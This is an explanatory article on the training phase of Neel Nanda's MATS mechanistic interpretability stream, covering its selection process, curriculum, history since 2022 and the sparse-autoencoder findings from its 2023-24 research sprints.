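# The training phase and research sprints of Neel Nanda's MATS interpretability stream

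## What is the training phase, and how does it choose researchers?

The training phase of Neel Nanda's MATS stream is a five-week online programme in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Around thirty people take part at a time. They spend three part-time weeks learning the field's methods and two full-time weeks on a research project, normally in pairs. Nanda then picks between a quarter and a third of them, based mostly on that project, to do longer research under his supervision.

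MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, pairs people who are new to AI safety research with experienced mentors, and a stream is the group working under one mentor or team of mentors. The programme began as SERI MATS, named after a Stanford group on existential risk. In an August 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda named Evan Hubinger as its original mentor. The programme has since grown. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, in MATS's retrospective on winter 2023-24, counted 63 scholars out of 429 applicants for the fifth round. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows, as scholars are now called, and 100 mentors. The programme moved to three cohorts a year with the *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*.

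The main part of MATS is the research phase, 10 to 12 weeks of mentored work, usually in Berkeley. Some scholars then stay on for an extension of several months. Since winter 2023-24, most MATS scholars have entered the research phase straight from their applications, but Nanda's scholars have had to get through the training phase first.

Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has done much of this mentoring in his spare time. In the 2023 interview, he said each project took him about two hours a week and that he was extroverted enough to enjoy having nine mentees in the evenings. He has now worked with about 60 scholars, according to *Neel Nanda*, MATS's profile of his stream.

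### What the trainees study

Mechanistic interpretability starts from the hypothesis that the weights a network learns in training implement algorithms a person could follow, even though nobody wrote those millions or billions of numbers by hand.

Most of the projects are about language models and use the same few terms. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs them through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Activations are the numbers it computes for a particular text, unlike the weights, which are the same for every text. The residual stream is the running list of activations at each token, which every layer reads and adds to. An attention head is a component that moves information to a token's position from earlier positions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes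 each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. A feature is a property of the text that the network represents in its activations, such as being in French. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one recognisable computation.

Nanda's example in the interview was a circuit for predicting repeated text. If "Neel Nanda" has appeared earlier in a text and "Neel" appears again, "Nanda" is a good guess for the next word. To use this pattern, the network first has to store at each token which token came before it. An attention head called an induction head can then find the token that followed "Neel" last time and predict it again. Nanda said these heads occur in basically every model he and others had examined, up to 70 billion parameters.

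Features are often harder to isolate than in this example. Networks seem to pack more features into their activations than they have neurons, so a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network meant to undo this packing. It rewrites the activations as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set. Nanda lectured on SAEs in the 2023 training phase. By 2025 he was warning applicants that they could easily waste effort on SAEs when a simpler method would work as well.

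That warning is part of a wider change in Nanda's views, which matters to applicants because his taste in problems affects whom he selects. According to MATS, since mid-2024 he has become more pessimistic about completely reverse-engineering networks and more hopeful about "pragmatic" work on problems that bear on safety. This work can involve studying a model's internals in depth, or just reading the model's written reasoning and intervening on it.

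### The runs since 2022

The training phase goes back at least to winter 2022-23, though there is little evidence about the early runs. Rocket and colleagues quote Jay Bailey, a trainee from that winter who did not get into the in-person phase, so the training phase was already filtering trainees by then. They also quote Itamar Pres, a trainee from summer 2023, who remembered it as five weeks long, including a research sprint.

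In summer 2023, all of MATS still had a training phase, which ran from 5 to 30 June. Of the 69 people who entered it, 60 continued. Most of those who didn't were working with two mentors who chose whom to keep mainly on the basis of a research sprint at the end of the phase. Nanda appears to have been one of those mentors. He had nine mentees that August, but it is unclear how many people started the summer under him. He told The Inside View that his mentees had spent much of their first month working through his blog guide to getting started in the field.

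For other streams, the core of the training phase was Alignment 201, a general course on AI alignment from the course provider AI Safety Fundamentals. MATS dropped it for winter 2023-24. Rocket and colleagues give shortage of time and scholars' feedback as the reasons, and add that the course's designers had worked under constraints that MATS did not share: remote study, modest hours, little facilitation and students of every background. Attendance had been poor too. In summer 2023 about a quarter of scholars went to none of the four discussion groups and only some 15% went to all of them, probably because many mentors had set reading of their own. MATS put a seven-week series of strategy discussions in its place, during the research phase itself. (Half the scholars would have liked fewer of those as well.)

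Nanda still had a reason to run his version, because he had not yet chosen his scholars. Other mentors had mostly chosen theirs before Alignment 201 began, so losing it did not affect their selection. Rocket and colleagues call Nanda's training phase "indispensable" to how he picks scholars.

His stream has kept its own calendar ever since. In a comment on *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant's account of the summer 2024 round, Nanda stressed that his admissions worked very differently from other mentors'. That summer's MATS research phase ran for ten weeks in Berkeley. Nanda's applications for the next two cohorts had already closed when MATS published its general calls, *Apply to MATS 7.0* and *Apply to MATS 8.0*. MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives dates for the summer 2025 research phase. The two cohorts after that have full timetables, one in the listing *Neel Nanda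 MATS Applications* and the other in Ha (2025), *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*. A dash in the table marks missing information.

| Cohort | Training phase (online) | Research phase (in person) | Advancing | Source for dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023-24 | 20 Nov–22 Dec 2023 | 8 Jan–15 Mar 2024, Berkeley | 10 of 30 | Rocket and colleagues |
| Summer 2024 | – | 10 weeks, Berkeley | – | MATS |
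| Winter 2024-25 | – | 6 Jan–14 Mar 2025, Berkeley | – | *Apply to MATS 7.0* |
| Summer 2025 | – | 16 Jun–22 Aug 2025, Berkeley | 8 | MATS |
| Winter 2026 | 29 Sep–31 Oct 2025 | 5 Jan–27 Mar 2026, Berkeley | about 8 of 32 (planned) | *Neel Nanda MATS Applications* |
| Summer 2026 | 2 Feb–6 Mar 2026 | 1 Jun–21 Aug 2026 | about 8 of 32 (planned) | Ha |

The 2026 figures are targets from the announcements, not counts of who advanced. The February–March 2026 run seems to have gone ahead, since an unsigned MATS analysis, *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, finds 23 of Nanda's trainees among the applicants to the summer cohort.

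The format's future is less certain. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability mentor and former scholar of Nanda's, writes in his MATS profile, *Arthur Conmy*, that he will interview people from Nanda's research sprint whom Nanda does not get to work with. MATS displays that profile alongside its winter 2027 streams, but the sentence is undated and could be left over from an earlier round. In explaining how to apply for winter 2027, MATS describes one central process for everybody and does not mention a separate one for Nanda.

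### From application to sprint

Applicants first do a small piece of research. For winter 2023-24, Nanda asked them to spend about 10 hours, and for fairness no more than 16, on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability and to show him their progress. A nearly identical task for summer 2023 allowed up to 20 hours, and applicants were told they did not need to solve the problem, know the field or even feel that they knew what they were doing. By August 2025, applicants chose their own problem, spent about 12 hours on it, with a maximum of 20, and submitted a write-up with an executive summary. Time spent on general learning beforehand does not count towards the limit. Applicants may also submit interpretability work they have already done, which Nanda holds to a higher standard.

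Nanda said in 2025 that the ideal application teaches him something new. In practice, this means stating a hypothesis about a model, gathering evidence for and against it, and writing up both clearly. He also values clear writing, technical skill, truth-seeking, scepticism, pragmatism and what researchers call taste, the ability to pick interesting problems and make good decisions about them. He recommends that applicants use language models for the coding and writing, because he wants to know how well they would do research with the tools they would really have. Applicants remain responsible for the quality of the result, and he rejects write-ups that read like careless machine output.

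He says credentials matter less, and his choice of scholars supports this to some degree. The 33 scholars in his four cohorts up to mid-2025 included nine who were doing or had recently finished a PhD in machine learning, but also seven undergraduates, five former software engineers and two quantitative traders. Five of his eight scholars in summer 2025 had little or no previous experience of mechanistic interpretability. He does accept people without credentials, then, though a list of successful candidates cannot show how such people fared among all who applied.

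In 2023, applications closed on 10 November, decisions went out on the 17th and the training phase started on the 20th. Successful applicants in 2025 had nearly two weeks between the decision and the start. In both years, the education weeks offered talks, reading and short practice projects, followed by the sprint, which largely determines who continues. Rocket and colleagues write that Nanda decided "primarily" on sprint performance in 2023, and Nanda told 2025 applicants much the same.

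In winter 2023-24, 10 of the 30 people Nanda accepted into the training phase (33%) advanced beyond it. The plan for autumn 2025 was for 8 of about 32 (25%) to advance. An applicant's chances are lower because they must first get into the training phase, but how much lower is unknown. Rocket and colleagues report that acceptance rates in winter 2023-24 ranged from 2.6% to 33% depending on the mentor, but they don't give Nanda's.

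Nanda takes so few scholars into the research phase mostly because his time is limited. He meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, so eight scholars in four pairs take six hours, on top of his full-time job. Ten was a large group by MATS's standards. Rocket and colleagues defend harsh selection across the whole programme on similar grounds. They expect most of MATS's impact to come from a small number of exceptional people, and because mentors' hours are scarce, they would rather turn away a strong candidate than admit a weak one. A training phase eases this tradeoff somewhat, because thirty people can learn from the same lecture and Nanda can see two weeks of their work before committing to weekly meetings.

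### Pay and auditors

According to a retrospective by Rocket and colleagues, 24 trainees in the 2023 run received a stipend of $4,800 for the five weeks, while 15 others took part without one because of funding constraints. They also report that 30 people were accepted and another 14 attended as auditors, knowing that they could not advance. The totals don't match, since the stipend figures add up to 39 people and the admission figures to 44.

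Later trainees seem to have had better financial terms. Nanda advertised the autumn 2025 phase as paid. MATS promises $4,800 to anyone he turns down after it, and lists $4,200 for scholars who complete both the training phase and the main programme.

Rocket and colleagues treat the number of auditors as evidence that the training phase is worth doing even for people who go no further. It is some evidence, since fourteen people gave up their time with no prize to compete for. But they signed up before they knew what the training was like, and as far as MATS knows, none of them completed the research sprint, although Nanda allowed them to. Their participation therefore suggests that the education weeks are appealing, but it is hardly any evidence that the two-week sprint is, and selection depends on the sprint.

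### Those who do not advance

Most trainees are not selected, and Nanda says he designed the phase with them in mind. In summer 2025, five people who did only the training phase found another MATS mentor as a result, and Nanda helped eight to ten people from the same group write papers based on their sprint projects. Some people may be counted in both figures, and the exact share who benefited can't be calculated without the size of that summer's intake. If it was near the usual thirty, a fair share of the roughly twenty who were not selected found a mentor or worked on a paper. Those who are not selected can also apply again.

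In its unsigned 2026 analysis, MATS found that 13 of the 23 Nanda trainees in the summer 2026 pool (57%) had each been ranked by at least one stream as a candidate it wanted, compared with 19% of all empirical-track applicants who reached mentor review. This comparison makes the training phase look slightly better than it should, because Nanda's own ranking may account for some of the 13 and his trainees had already survived one round of selection. Still, 14 of the 23 had failed MATS's central scoring of applications, and streams ranked eight of those 14, so Nanda and his colleagues apparently saw something in them that the scoring missed or didn't measure.

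The main benefit for trainees may be finding out whether they want to do this work. Bailey, who was turned down in winter 2022-23, told MATS that the process had helped him understand whether he wanted to pursue interpretability long term and had clarified his plans for contributing to alignment. Pres, writing almost a year after the summer 2023 run, said it had given him confidence in his intuitions while sharpening his scepticism. Both statements are warm and quite specific, but MATS selected them for publication.

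Nanda tries to judge what applicants could become and not just what they have done, and he admits that this judgement is very noisy. Other mentors face the same problem. MATS (2026), a companion to the unsigned analysis, estimates that applications could have predicted 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their scholars in three recent cohorts. Such low figures are a decent argument for a trial period, since a mentor should learn more from two weeks of research than from a form. But the trial also involves luck, because a pair can pick a problem that turns out to have nothing in it, and each partner's prospects depend partly on the other. Nanda mainly tries to limit the harm from mistakes, by letting people reapply and by trying to make both the application and the five weeks useful whatever the outcome. He reports that some unsuccessful applicants enjoyed the task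 so much that they decided on a research career.

Nanda warns applicants that some people find the competition very stressful. He says trainees generally treat each other well, partly because they need partners for the sprint, but everyone knows roughly what the odds are. Bailey called the stream demanding, and added that Nanda expects it not to suit everyone and is very clear that there is no shame in that. Most events take place between 5 and 8 pm UK time, which is the middle of the night in much of Asia, and people with full-time jobs may struggle to find the time. Nanda has thirty-odd trainees, so those who want close direction are likely to be disappointed. He says trainees can get value from the phase without the live events, and that its lack of structure suits some people very well and others badly.

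Nanda reports that the median participant rates the training phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. Participants had to imagine how they would otherwise have spent those five weeks, and Nanda published the figure in a call for new applicants. It is consistent with what Bailey and Pres wrote, and like their statements, it measures how people felt about the programme more than what they learned.

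## What do participants do in the five weeks?

On its programme page for winter 2023-24, MATS calls the sprint the focus of the whole programme. The education weeks were meant to give trainees a general grounding in mechanistic interpretability and the tools to start a project quickly. In its call for applicants, MATS (2023) had mentioned only two weeks of learning, but the dates in the call leave room for three.

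Trainees mostly decided for themselves how to spend the education weeks, but Nanda recommended a rough split. The table converts this split into hours, assuming a 20-hour week. That figure is illustrative, since MATS says only that these weeks are part-time.

| Activity | Share of time | Hours per week | Hours over three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair programming | 1/6 | 3 h 20 min | 10 |
| Coding alone: replicating papers, doing research | 1/3 | 6 h 40 min | 20 |
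| Reading papers, discussion groups | 1/3 | 6 h 40 min | 20 |
| Whichever events seem most important | 1/6 | 3 h 20 min | 10 |

Participants spend half of their time writing code. Nanda's reason is that feedback in interpretability is unusually fast. Someone who knows the basics can run a simple experiment on a small model within minutes, so they can check a paper's claims while reading it. He thinks people from academic backgrounds are especially prone to reading for months before they try anything.

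Sixty hours could easily be too short for a complete beginner to learn the fundamentals before the sprint. Nanda once made very tentative guesses at how long the fundamentals in his getting-started guide would take: general machine learning, building a transformer, learning the software and surveying the field. His guesses add up to between 35 and 100 hours, depending on what the person already knows. But few trainees can have been complete beginners, because they had already spent at least 10 hours on a research problem to apply. MATS also gave them a checklist of key fundamentals and asked them to prioritize it over everything else.

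### Talks, live research and discussion

Nanda lectured on the field's core techniques and on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A September 2025 version of his guide includes four techniques he has come to regard as essential. The first is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to find out which activations matter. The second is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect some property of the text. Researchers also collect the texts that make a neuron or feature respond most strongly, to guess what it represents. The fourth is the SAE, which Nanda expects newcomers to be able to use but not to train.

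In other sessions he did research live while trainees watched. A live session shows the wrong guesses that a lecture usually leaves out, and how quickly an experienced researcher drops them. *How I Think About My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025) offers recordings of his research as examples of how to explore an unfamiliar problem. He thinks a researcher who is exploring should make a new plot every few minutes if the experiments run fast enough.

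The group also brainstormed open problems, which trainees would soon need for the sprint. Because beginners are bad at judging how hard a problem is, Nanda advised them in the guide to pick one that looked really easy, and to move on to something harder if it did turn out to be easy. He has since recommended spending at least an hour writing down 20 or more ideas before looking for the good ones.

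There were also discussion groups, including one on the question "Is Mech Interp Useful?". Researchers still ask that question. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts, but that over the past year it has moved towards work that it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic researchers wrote three of the four papers that the 2023 trainees read together.

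### The four papers in the reading groups

The oldest is *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda, Olsson and colleagues. They studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, and found induction heads in the two-layer ones. They also analyzed separately which earlier tokens each attention head attends to and what it copies from them. Trainees need to understand the paper's picture of the residual stream as a running sum, because many later techniques rely on measuring what each component adds to that sum.

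Wang, Variengien, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for a circuit in a real language model, GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", the indirect object, and they traced the prediction to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name to the output. Trainees need to learn both the method and a caution about interpreting its results. When the researchers disabled the main copying heads, backup heads took over, so seeing little change after removing a component does not show that it was unused.

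*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) shows that tiny networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions if each feature is rarely active, though the features then interfere with each other somewhat. SAEs are meant to undo this packing, called superposition, so trainees need the paper to understand why people train SAEs.

Bricken, Templeton, Batson and colleagues then tried SAEs on a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity*, published in October 2023, weeks before the training phase began. They extracted thousands of features from a layer of 512 neurons, including features for Arabic script and DNA sequences, and human raters found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. Trainees can learn from how the researchers checked an interpretation, by looking at both the texts that activate a feature and its effect on the model's predictions.

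Researchers have since questioned how much superposition explains. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisits InceptionV1, an image model that supplied some of the field's best-known examples of confusing neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in a version with ordinary improvements to the architecture and the same model size and training data. Cammarata calls the wider argument a working hypothesis. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) finds that single neurons in language models generally detect harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

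*Toy Models* still shows that small networks can superpose features, but both results weaken the further assumption that a researcher must untangle a large model with an SAE to understand its parts. That assumption was most popular when the 2023 trainees learned the field.

### Pair programming

MATS encouraged every trainee to do at least one pair programming session a week. The driver writes the code and handles the details, while the navigator plans the overall structure and gives advice. They talk often about what is going on and what confuses them, and swap roles every half hour, preferably when a chime goes off.

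The simplest benefit of pairing is that an appointment with someone else gets people to code. They also pick up habits from their partners that are hard to write down, such as how to react to a strange result or decide a bug is not worth chasing.

Pairing also let trainees try out sprint partners. They had about three weeks to find someone for a project that both partners' chances of advancing would depend on. On the illustrative timetable, a trainee could spend ten hours with three different people and, by swapping roles every half hour, see how each of them worked in both. A trainee who kept the same partner throughout would know that person better but have nobody to compare them with.

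### ARENA exercises and activation patching

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a bootcamp in AI safety engineering. People who don't attend can also use its exercises. The evidence that trainees used this kind of material in 2023 comes from Nanda's guide, which MATS told them to follow. The guide's section on fundamentals was largely built around tutorials by Callum McDougall, who also writes exercises for ARENA. Readers were supposed to work through them and check that they understood about 80% of the solutions.

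An undated set of SAE exercises, *sae-exercises-mats*, provides a more direct link. McDougall explains there that the exercises were meant for the upcoming ARENA 3.0, but that releasing them separately seemed useful after conversations with Nanda and others in MATS interpretability streams. This suggests that McDougall had people in these streams in mind, but doesn't show how many trainees did the exercises.

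The exercises begin with the tiny networks from *Toy Models*. The trainee trains SAEs on these networks and tries to recover every feature. The correct features are already known, so a failed SAE is easy to spot. The trainee then interprets an SAE trained on a real transformer, where the correct features are unknown. One of its features responds to opening brackets after code related to Django, a web framework, and predicts that the word "django" comes next. McDougall supplies unfinished functions for the trainee to complete, tests to check them and full solutions for anyone who is stuck.

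Nanda recommended ARENA by name in his April 2025 account of the research process, and in his September guide he directs beginners to its chapter on coding a transformer like GPT-2 from scratch. ARENA (2025) offers a replication of the indirect object paper as sample material for its January 2026 course.

That task is a good way to see how activation patching works. The trainee starts with two prompts that differ in a single name:

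- Clean: "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", where the right answer is "Mary".
- Corrupted: "When John and Mary went to the shops, Mary gave the bag to", where the right answer is "John".

The trainee measures the model's preference as its score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". This difference should be positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one. Next, the trainee runs the clean prompt and saves all the activations. Then comes the patch: the trainee runs the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites the activation at one chosen place with the saved one and lets the model carry on from there. The effect is easiest to read on a scale from the corrupted result to the clean one:

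score = (patched difference − corrupted difference) / (clean difference − corrupted difference)

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it completely restored the preference for "Mary". For example, if the difference were 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted prompt and 1.5 after the patch, the score would be 4.5/6, or 0.75.

Repeating this at every layer and token of the residual stream shows where patching has an effect. It takes 180 short runs, because GPT-2 small has 12 layers and the prompt has 15 tokens, counting a marker at the start. In the early layers, nearly all the effect is at the second occurrence of a name, the only place where the prompts differ. Around the seventh and eighth layers, the effect moves to the last token, where the model makes its prediction. The trainee can then patch the 144 attention heads one at a time to find which ones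 move the information.

Both prompts call for a name, so the components that make the model predict a name do the same thing in each. Patching them has little effect, so they barely show up on the map. To find them, the trainee would need a different corrupted prompt.

### Two weeks on one project

A trainee working 40 hours a week in 2023 would have had about 80 hours for the sprint project, five times the maximum for that year's application task.

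Nanda's fullest account of how to run such a project dates from April 2025, so it shows how he thinks rather than what he told the 2023 trainees. He divides research into choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses and writing up, and calls the last three stages "explore, understand, distill". He wrote the account for empirical work with short feedback loops, and warns that it reflects his own experience.

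Choosing a problem well takes research taste, which people acquire slowly because they may wait months to learn whether a choice was good. Nanda therefore suggests that beginners borrow a mentor's judgement, or replicate a paper and extend it. His earlier guide also suggested picking five promising problems, spending a day or two on each and keeping the best. That would take half to all of a sprint's ten working days, so trainees would have to do it during the education weeks.

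The aim of exploration is to gain information. A pair might start with a question as vague as what changes inside a language model when its developers train it to chat. They run many quick experiments, plot the results in different ways and record the interesting ones in a document. According to Nanda, junior researchers often get stuck here because they think they should already have a hypothesis and a clear next step, and feel bad that they don't. He considers this confusion normal and says it often takes up more than half of a project. In a sprint, that would mean reaching the second week without a firm hypothesis. He advises them to change approach after two hours without learning anything, and to feel free to change problem after two or three dead ends.

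The pair starts testing once it can write down a specific claim and say what evidence would count against it. Nanda's example is testing whether chat models store a summary of the user's request at the marker that ends the user's turn. A good experiment gives different results depending on which of several plausible explanations is true. The pair also needs to check for bugs and compare its method with simple alternatives, which often work better than elaborate ones. If the results are strange, the pair may go back to exploring.

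Writing up means reducing the work to a few claims and making a case for each that would persuade a sceptic. People often notice missing experiments only while writing up, so Nanda usually tells his scholars to start writing a month before a conference deadline. A sprint is half that long, and a pair that explores until the last few days may not have time to run any experiments they find are missing.

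Nanda prefers a carefully analysed negative result to a positive one with weak support. This matters because competition gives participants a reason to make their findings sound exciting. The judge's experience as an interpretability researcher probably helps, since he knows the common ways researchers fool themselves, but a pair with a negative result still has to trust that his stated preference is sincere.

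In 2023, pairs who advanced continued their sprint projects in the research phase, which began 17 days after the sprint ended. A problem chosen in a hurry in December could occupy them until March. Ha's summer 2026 timetable has about twelve weeks between the sprint and the research phase, which leaves far more time to reconsider.

### What had changed by 2025 and 2026

The outline was the same in autumn 2025. *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* lists multi-day research projects among the activities for the first three weeks. Trainees do these mini-projects with one another, so they can test a partnership on real research as well as on a coding exercise.

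Nanda's September 2025 guide recommends that such projects take one to five days each and be disposable. Beginners use them to practise exploring and testing, where mistakes show up quickly, and do not worry yet about finding an important problem or writing a paper. Afterwards they spend at least an hour working out what went wrong and what they would do differently. Doing several of these projects before the sprint should help more than reading several more papers, because the sprint requires the same skills.

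Participants also came to use language models routinely. In August 2025, Nanda recommended the code editor Cursor and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and gave applicants a text file of about 600,000 tokens of papers, tutorials and source code to load into the model. In the guide, he suggests explaining a technique to a language model and asking it for corrections. He advises pretending that someone else wrote the explanation, because models tend to flatter the user. He had noticed a marked improvement in his scholars over about six months and attributed much of it to better models.

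Coding help from language models changes which parts of the education weeks matter most. If a model can write the activation patching loop, a trainee no longer needs days to get one working, but still has to notice when the corrupted prompt is badly chosen. Nanda still wanted beginners to code the core techniques themselves, with as much help as they liked, as long as they could explain them.

In one of Nanda's 2025 starter exercises, the trainee has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, then runs a small model on them and subtracts its average activations on the sad prompts from those on the happy ones. The result is a steering vector, which should make the small model's writing happier when added to the residual stream. Another language model rates whether it does. The exercise does not require finding a circuit, which fits Nanda's turn towards pragmatic work.

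### The costs of so little structure

ARENA teaches some of the same material in almost the opposite way. It expects its thirty or so participants to attend in person for the whole course, except for an optional first week, and gives them structured exercises and teaching assistants. Every event on the draft schedule for Nanda's trainees was optional, and MATS advised them not to attend everything. They were also encouraged to organise events of their own.

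The freedom is probably good for people who already know how to program and train models, since they can skip what they know and spend the time on research. It is also a fair preview of the research phase, where Nanda expects people to work independently between weekly meetings. It is riskier for trainees with real gaps in their knowledge, who may not know which to fill first and have only three weeks to find out. The checklist and exercises with tests help with this, but they can't show that a research idea is hopeless, and Nanda has less time for each person as the group grows. In summer 2023, 19 people completed the training phase, compared with the 30 he accepted that winter.

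The events are held in the evening UK time, which is a smaller problem for most people but a serious one for some. In winter they run from 9 am to noon in California, 10:30 pm to 1:30 am in India and 1 to 4 am in Singapore. Under the recommended split, events take up only a sixth of the education weeks, but a trainee in Singapore could miss reading and discussion groups as well as lectures. Nanda says people can manage without the events. This is plausible for the lectures, since papers and tutorials cover much of the same material and recordings of his research are public.

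Participants who watch recordings of the evening sessions instead of attending them have a harder time finding a partner, because they have fewer chances to meet the others before the sprint begins. Partners in distant time zones can divide up a project and leave each other notes, but they have fewer hours to work together.

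## What did the sprints of 2023-24 find?

The best documented projects from the December 2023 sprint are both about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Connor Kissane and Robert Krzyzanowski took the method that *Towards Monosemanticity* had applied to an MLP layer and tried it on an attention layer. Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski tried to work out how a model computes the features an SAE finds. Nanda suggested both ideas, so the results are better evidence that trainees can carry out a good idea in two weeks than that they can think of one. He also advised both pairs, with help from Arthur Conmy on the first project and Senthooran Rajamanoharan on the second.

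### How an SAE works

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, define the standard SAE for a vector of activations x like this:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The encoder, in the top line, computes an activation for each of M features, where M is much larger than the number of entries in x. ReLU turns negative values into zeros. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and sums the results to get the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the W matrices and b vectors to make the loss small. The squared term penalizes reconstruction error, the sum of activations pushes most activations to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Every feature direction has length 1, because otherwise training could lower the activation penalty by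 shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how active features are. Suppose there is one feature, its activation should be 1, and λ is 1. The loss is then (1 − f)² + f, which is smallest at f = 0.5, half the correct value. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this shrinkage. In April 2024 they largely fixed it with a "gated" SAE, which determines whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is, and applies the penalty only to the first step. The sprint pairs had only the standard version.

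### Splitting a feature by attention head

Each attention head in a layer produces a vector, and an output matrix combines these vectors before the layer adds the result to the residual stream. Kissane and Krzyzanowski trained their SAE on the concatenated head vectors, before this matrix combines them. The matrix is linear, so they expected to find the same features on either side of it. But before the matrix, each part of the concatenated vector comes from a known head, so they could trace a feature to specific heads. They trained one SAE for the whole layer rather than one per head so that it could also find features that several heads produce together.

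Take a layer with two heads that output two numbers each. A feature has encoder weights (0.5, −1) for head 1 and (2, 0) for head 2, and on some token the heads output (4, 1) and (3, 4). Their contributions are:

- Head 1: 0.5 × 4 + (−1) × 1 = 1
- Head 2: 2 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 6

With a bias of −1, the feature's activation is 1 + 6 − 1 = 6. Most of it comes from head 2. If head 2 had output zeros, the total would have been 1 − 1 = 0 and the feature would have been off.

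If researchers treat the attention pattern as fixed, they can use the same arithmetic to split a head's contribution by source token. They can also get a rougher estimate of how much each head contributes, without using any text, by comparing the norm of each head's part of the feature's decoder direction.

### What the attention SAE found

The pair studied the second attention layer of GELU-2L, a two-layer model with eight heads per layer. Each head outputs 64 numbers, so the SAE's input had 512 entries. They gave the SAE 16,384 features and trained it overnight on one graphics card, using 2 billion tokens, 80% from web text and 20% from code.

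About 12 features were active on an average token, and the SAE recovered about 87% of the loss. The 87% comes from comparing the model's prediction error with the real activations, with the SAE's reconstruction in their place, and with zeros in their place. If zeros raised the error from 3 to 4, for example, an SAE that recovered 87% would raise it only to 3.13. Replacing a whole layer's output with zeros damages the model's predictions a lot, so the score may overstate how good the reconstruction is.

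About 24% of the features were dead, meaning they almost never activated. The pair looked at the first 50 features, found that 76% were alive, and judged 82% of those interpretable, or about 31 of the 50. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) describe a stricter procedure in a later paper, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. Two of them examined 30 random live features from each SAE. The evidence included the 20 texts that activated each feature most and a sample of weaker activations, and they accepted a feature only if they saw a clear pattern throughout. They accepted 83% of the features sampled from the GELU-2L SAE. With only 30 features, the 95% confidence interval is about 65% to 94%, and the raters were judging their own SAEs.

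The closer studies of single features are more convincing. One examined an induction feature for "board", which activates when, for example, "black" appears again after "blackboard". A single induction head explained 94% of the variation in the feature's activation, mostly by copying information from earlier "board" tokens. When the pair removed the feature, 82% of the resulting increase in the model's error was on tokens where "board" was the right answer. At low activations, the feature often responded to other things, and its overall correlation with a simple search for the "board" pattern was only 0.5.

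The pair found 586 similar features that drew at least 60% of their decoder weight from the induction head. Of these, 450 passed a behavioural test for induction, compared with 3 of 500 features from a comparison group. This is impressive for two weeks' work, but it is also a problem for SAEs. If a model needs an induction feature for each of its roughly 50,000 tokens, an SAE with 16,384 features is far too small, and a large model might have many such families of features.

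Other features were harder to explain. One, active in questions starting with "Which", drew on several heads, and the pair could not tell whether these heads performed one function together or slightly different ones. They also ran out of time to trace the "board" feature's whole circuit back through the first layer.

### From two layers to GPT-2 Small

*Attention Output SAEs* (Conmy, 2024) collects four posts that follow the project from the sprint to June 2024. The second, *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), extends the method to all 12 layers of that model with few changes to the training. The researchers again found induction features, along with features for the next item in a sequence, such as 17 after "15, 16", and one that predicted "half" after phrases like "two and a". The last was a surprise, because combining the current word with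 the type of word before it seems like something an MLP would do. The researchers warn that they already knew which kinds of feature to expect, and so probably noticed those more easily.

Their June paper, which Kissane and colleagues presented at an ICML 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability, gives results for three models:

| Model | Attention layers | Active features per token | Loss recovered | Live features judged interpretable |
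|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-2L | second of 2 | 12 | 87% | 83% |
| GPT-2 Small | all 12 | 3–21 | 76–99% | 60–97%, mean 80% |
| Gemma-2B | one | 90 | 75% | 66% |

The Gemma result is weaker on every measure. But it comes from one layer and a different training recipe, so size may not be the reason.

By then the group was using the SAEs to answer questions about the model. Krzyzanowski examined the ten features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads. Only 14 heads seemed to have a single function, which suggests that about 90% have several. Ten features are a small sample, and a person can miss what they have in common, but the group separately confirmed that one head helps both to copy digits and to complete web addresses.

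They also made progress on why models have so many induction heads that seem to do the same thing. GPT-2 Small has two in its sixth layer. The features suggested that one of them works mainly when at least two tokens in a row match an earlier passage, while the other needs only one. To test this, the group shortened longer matches in real passages to one token. The first head's average attention to the token that should come next fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the second head's was still 0.43.

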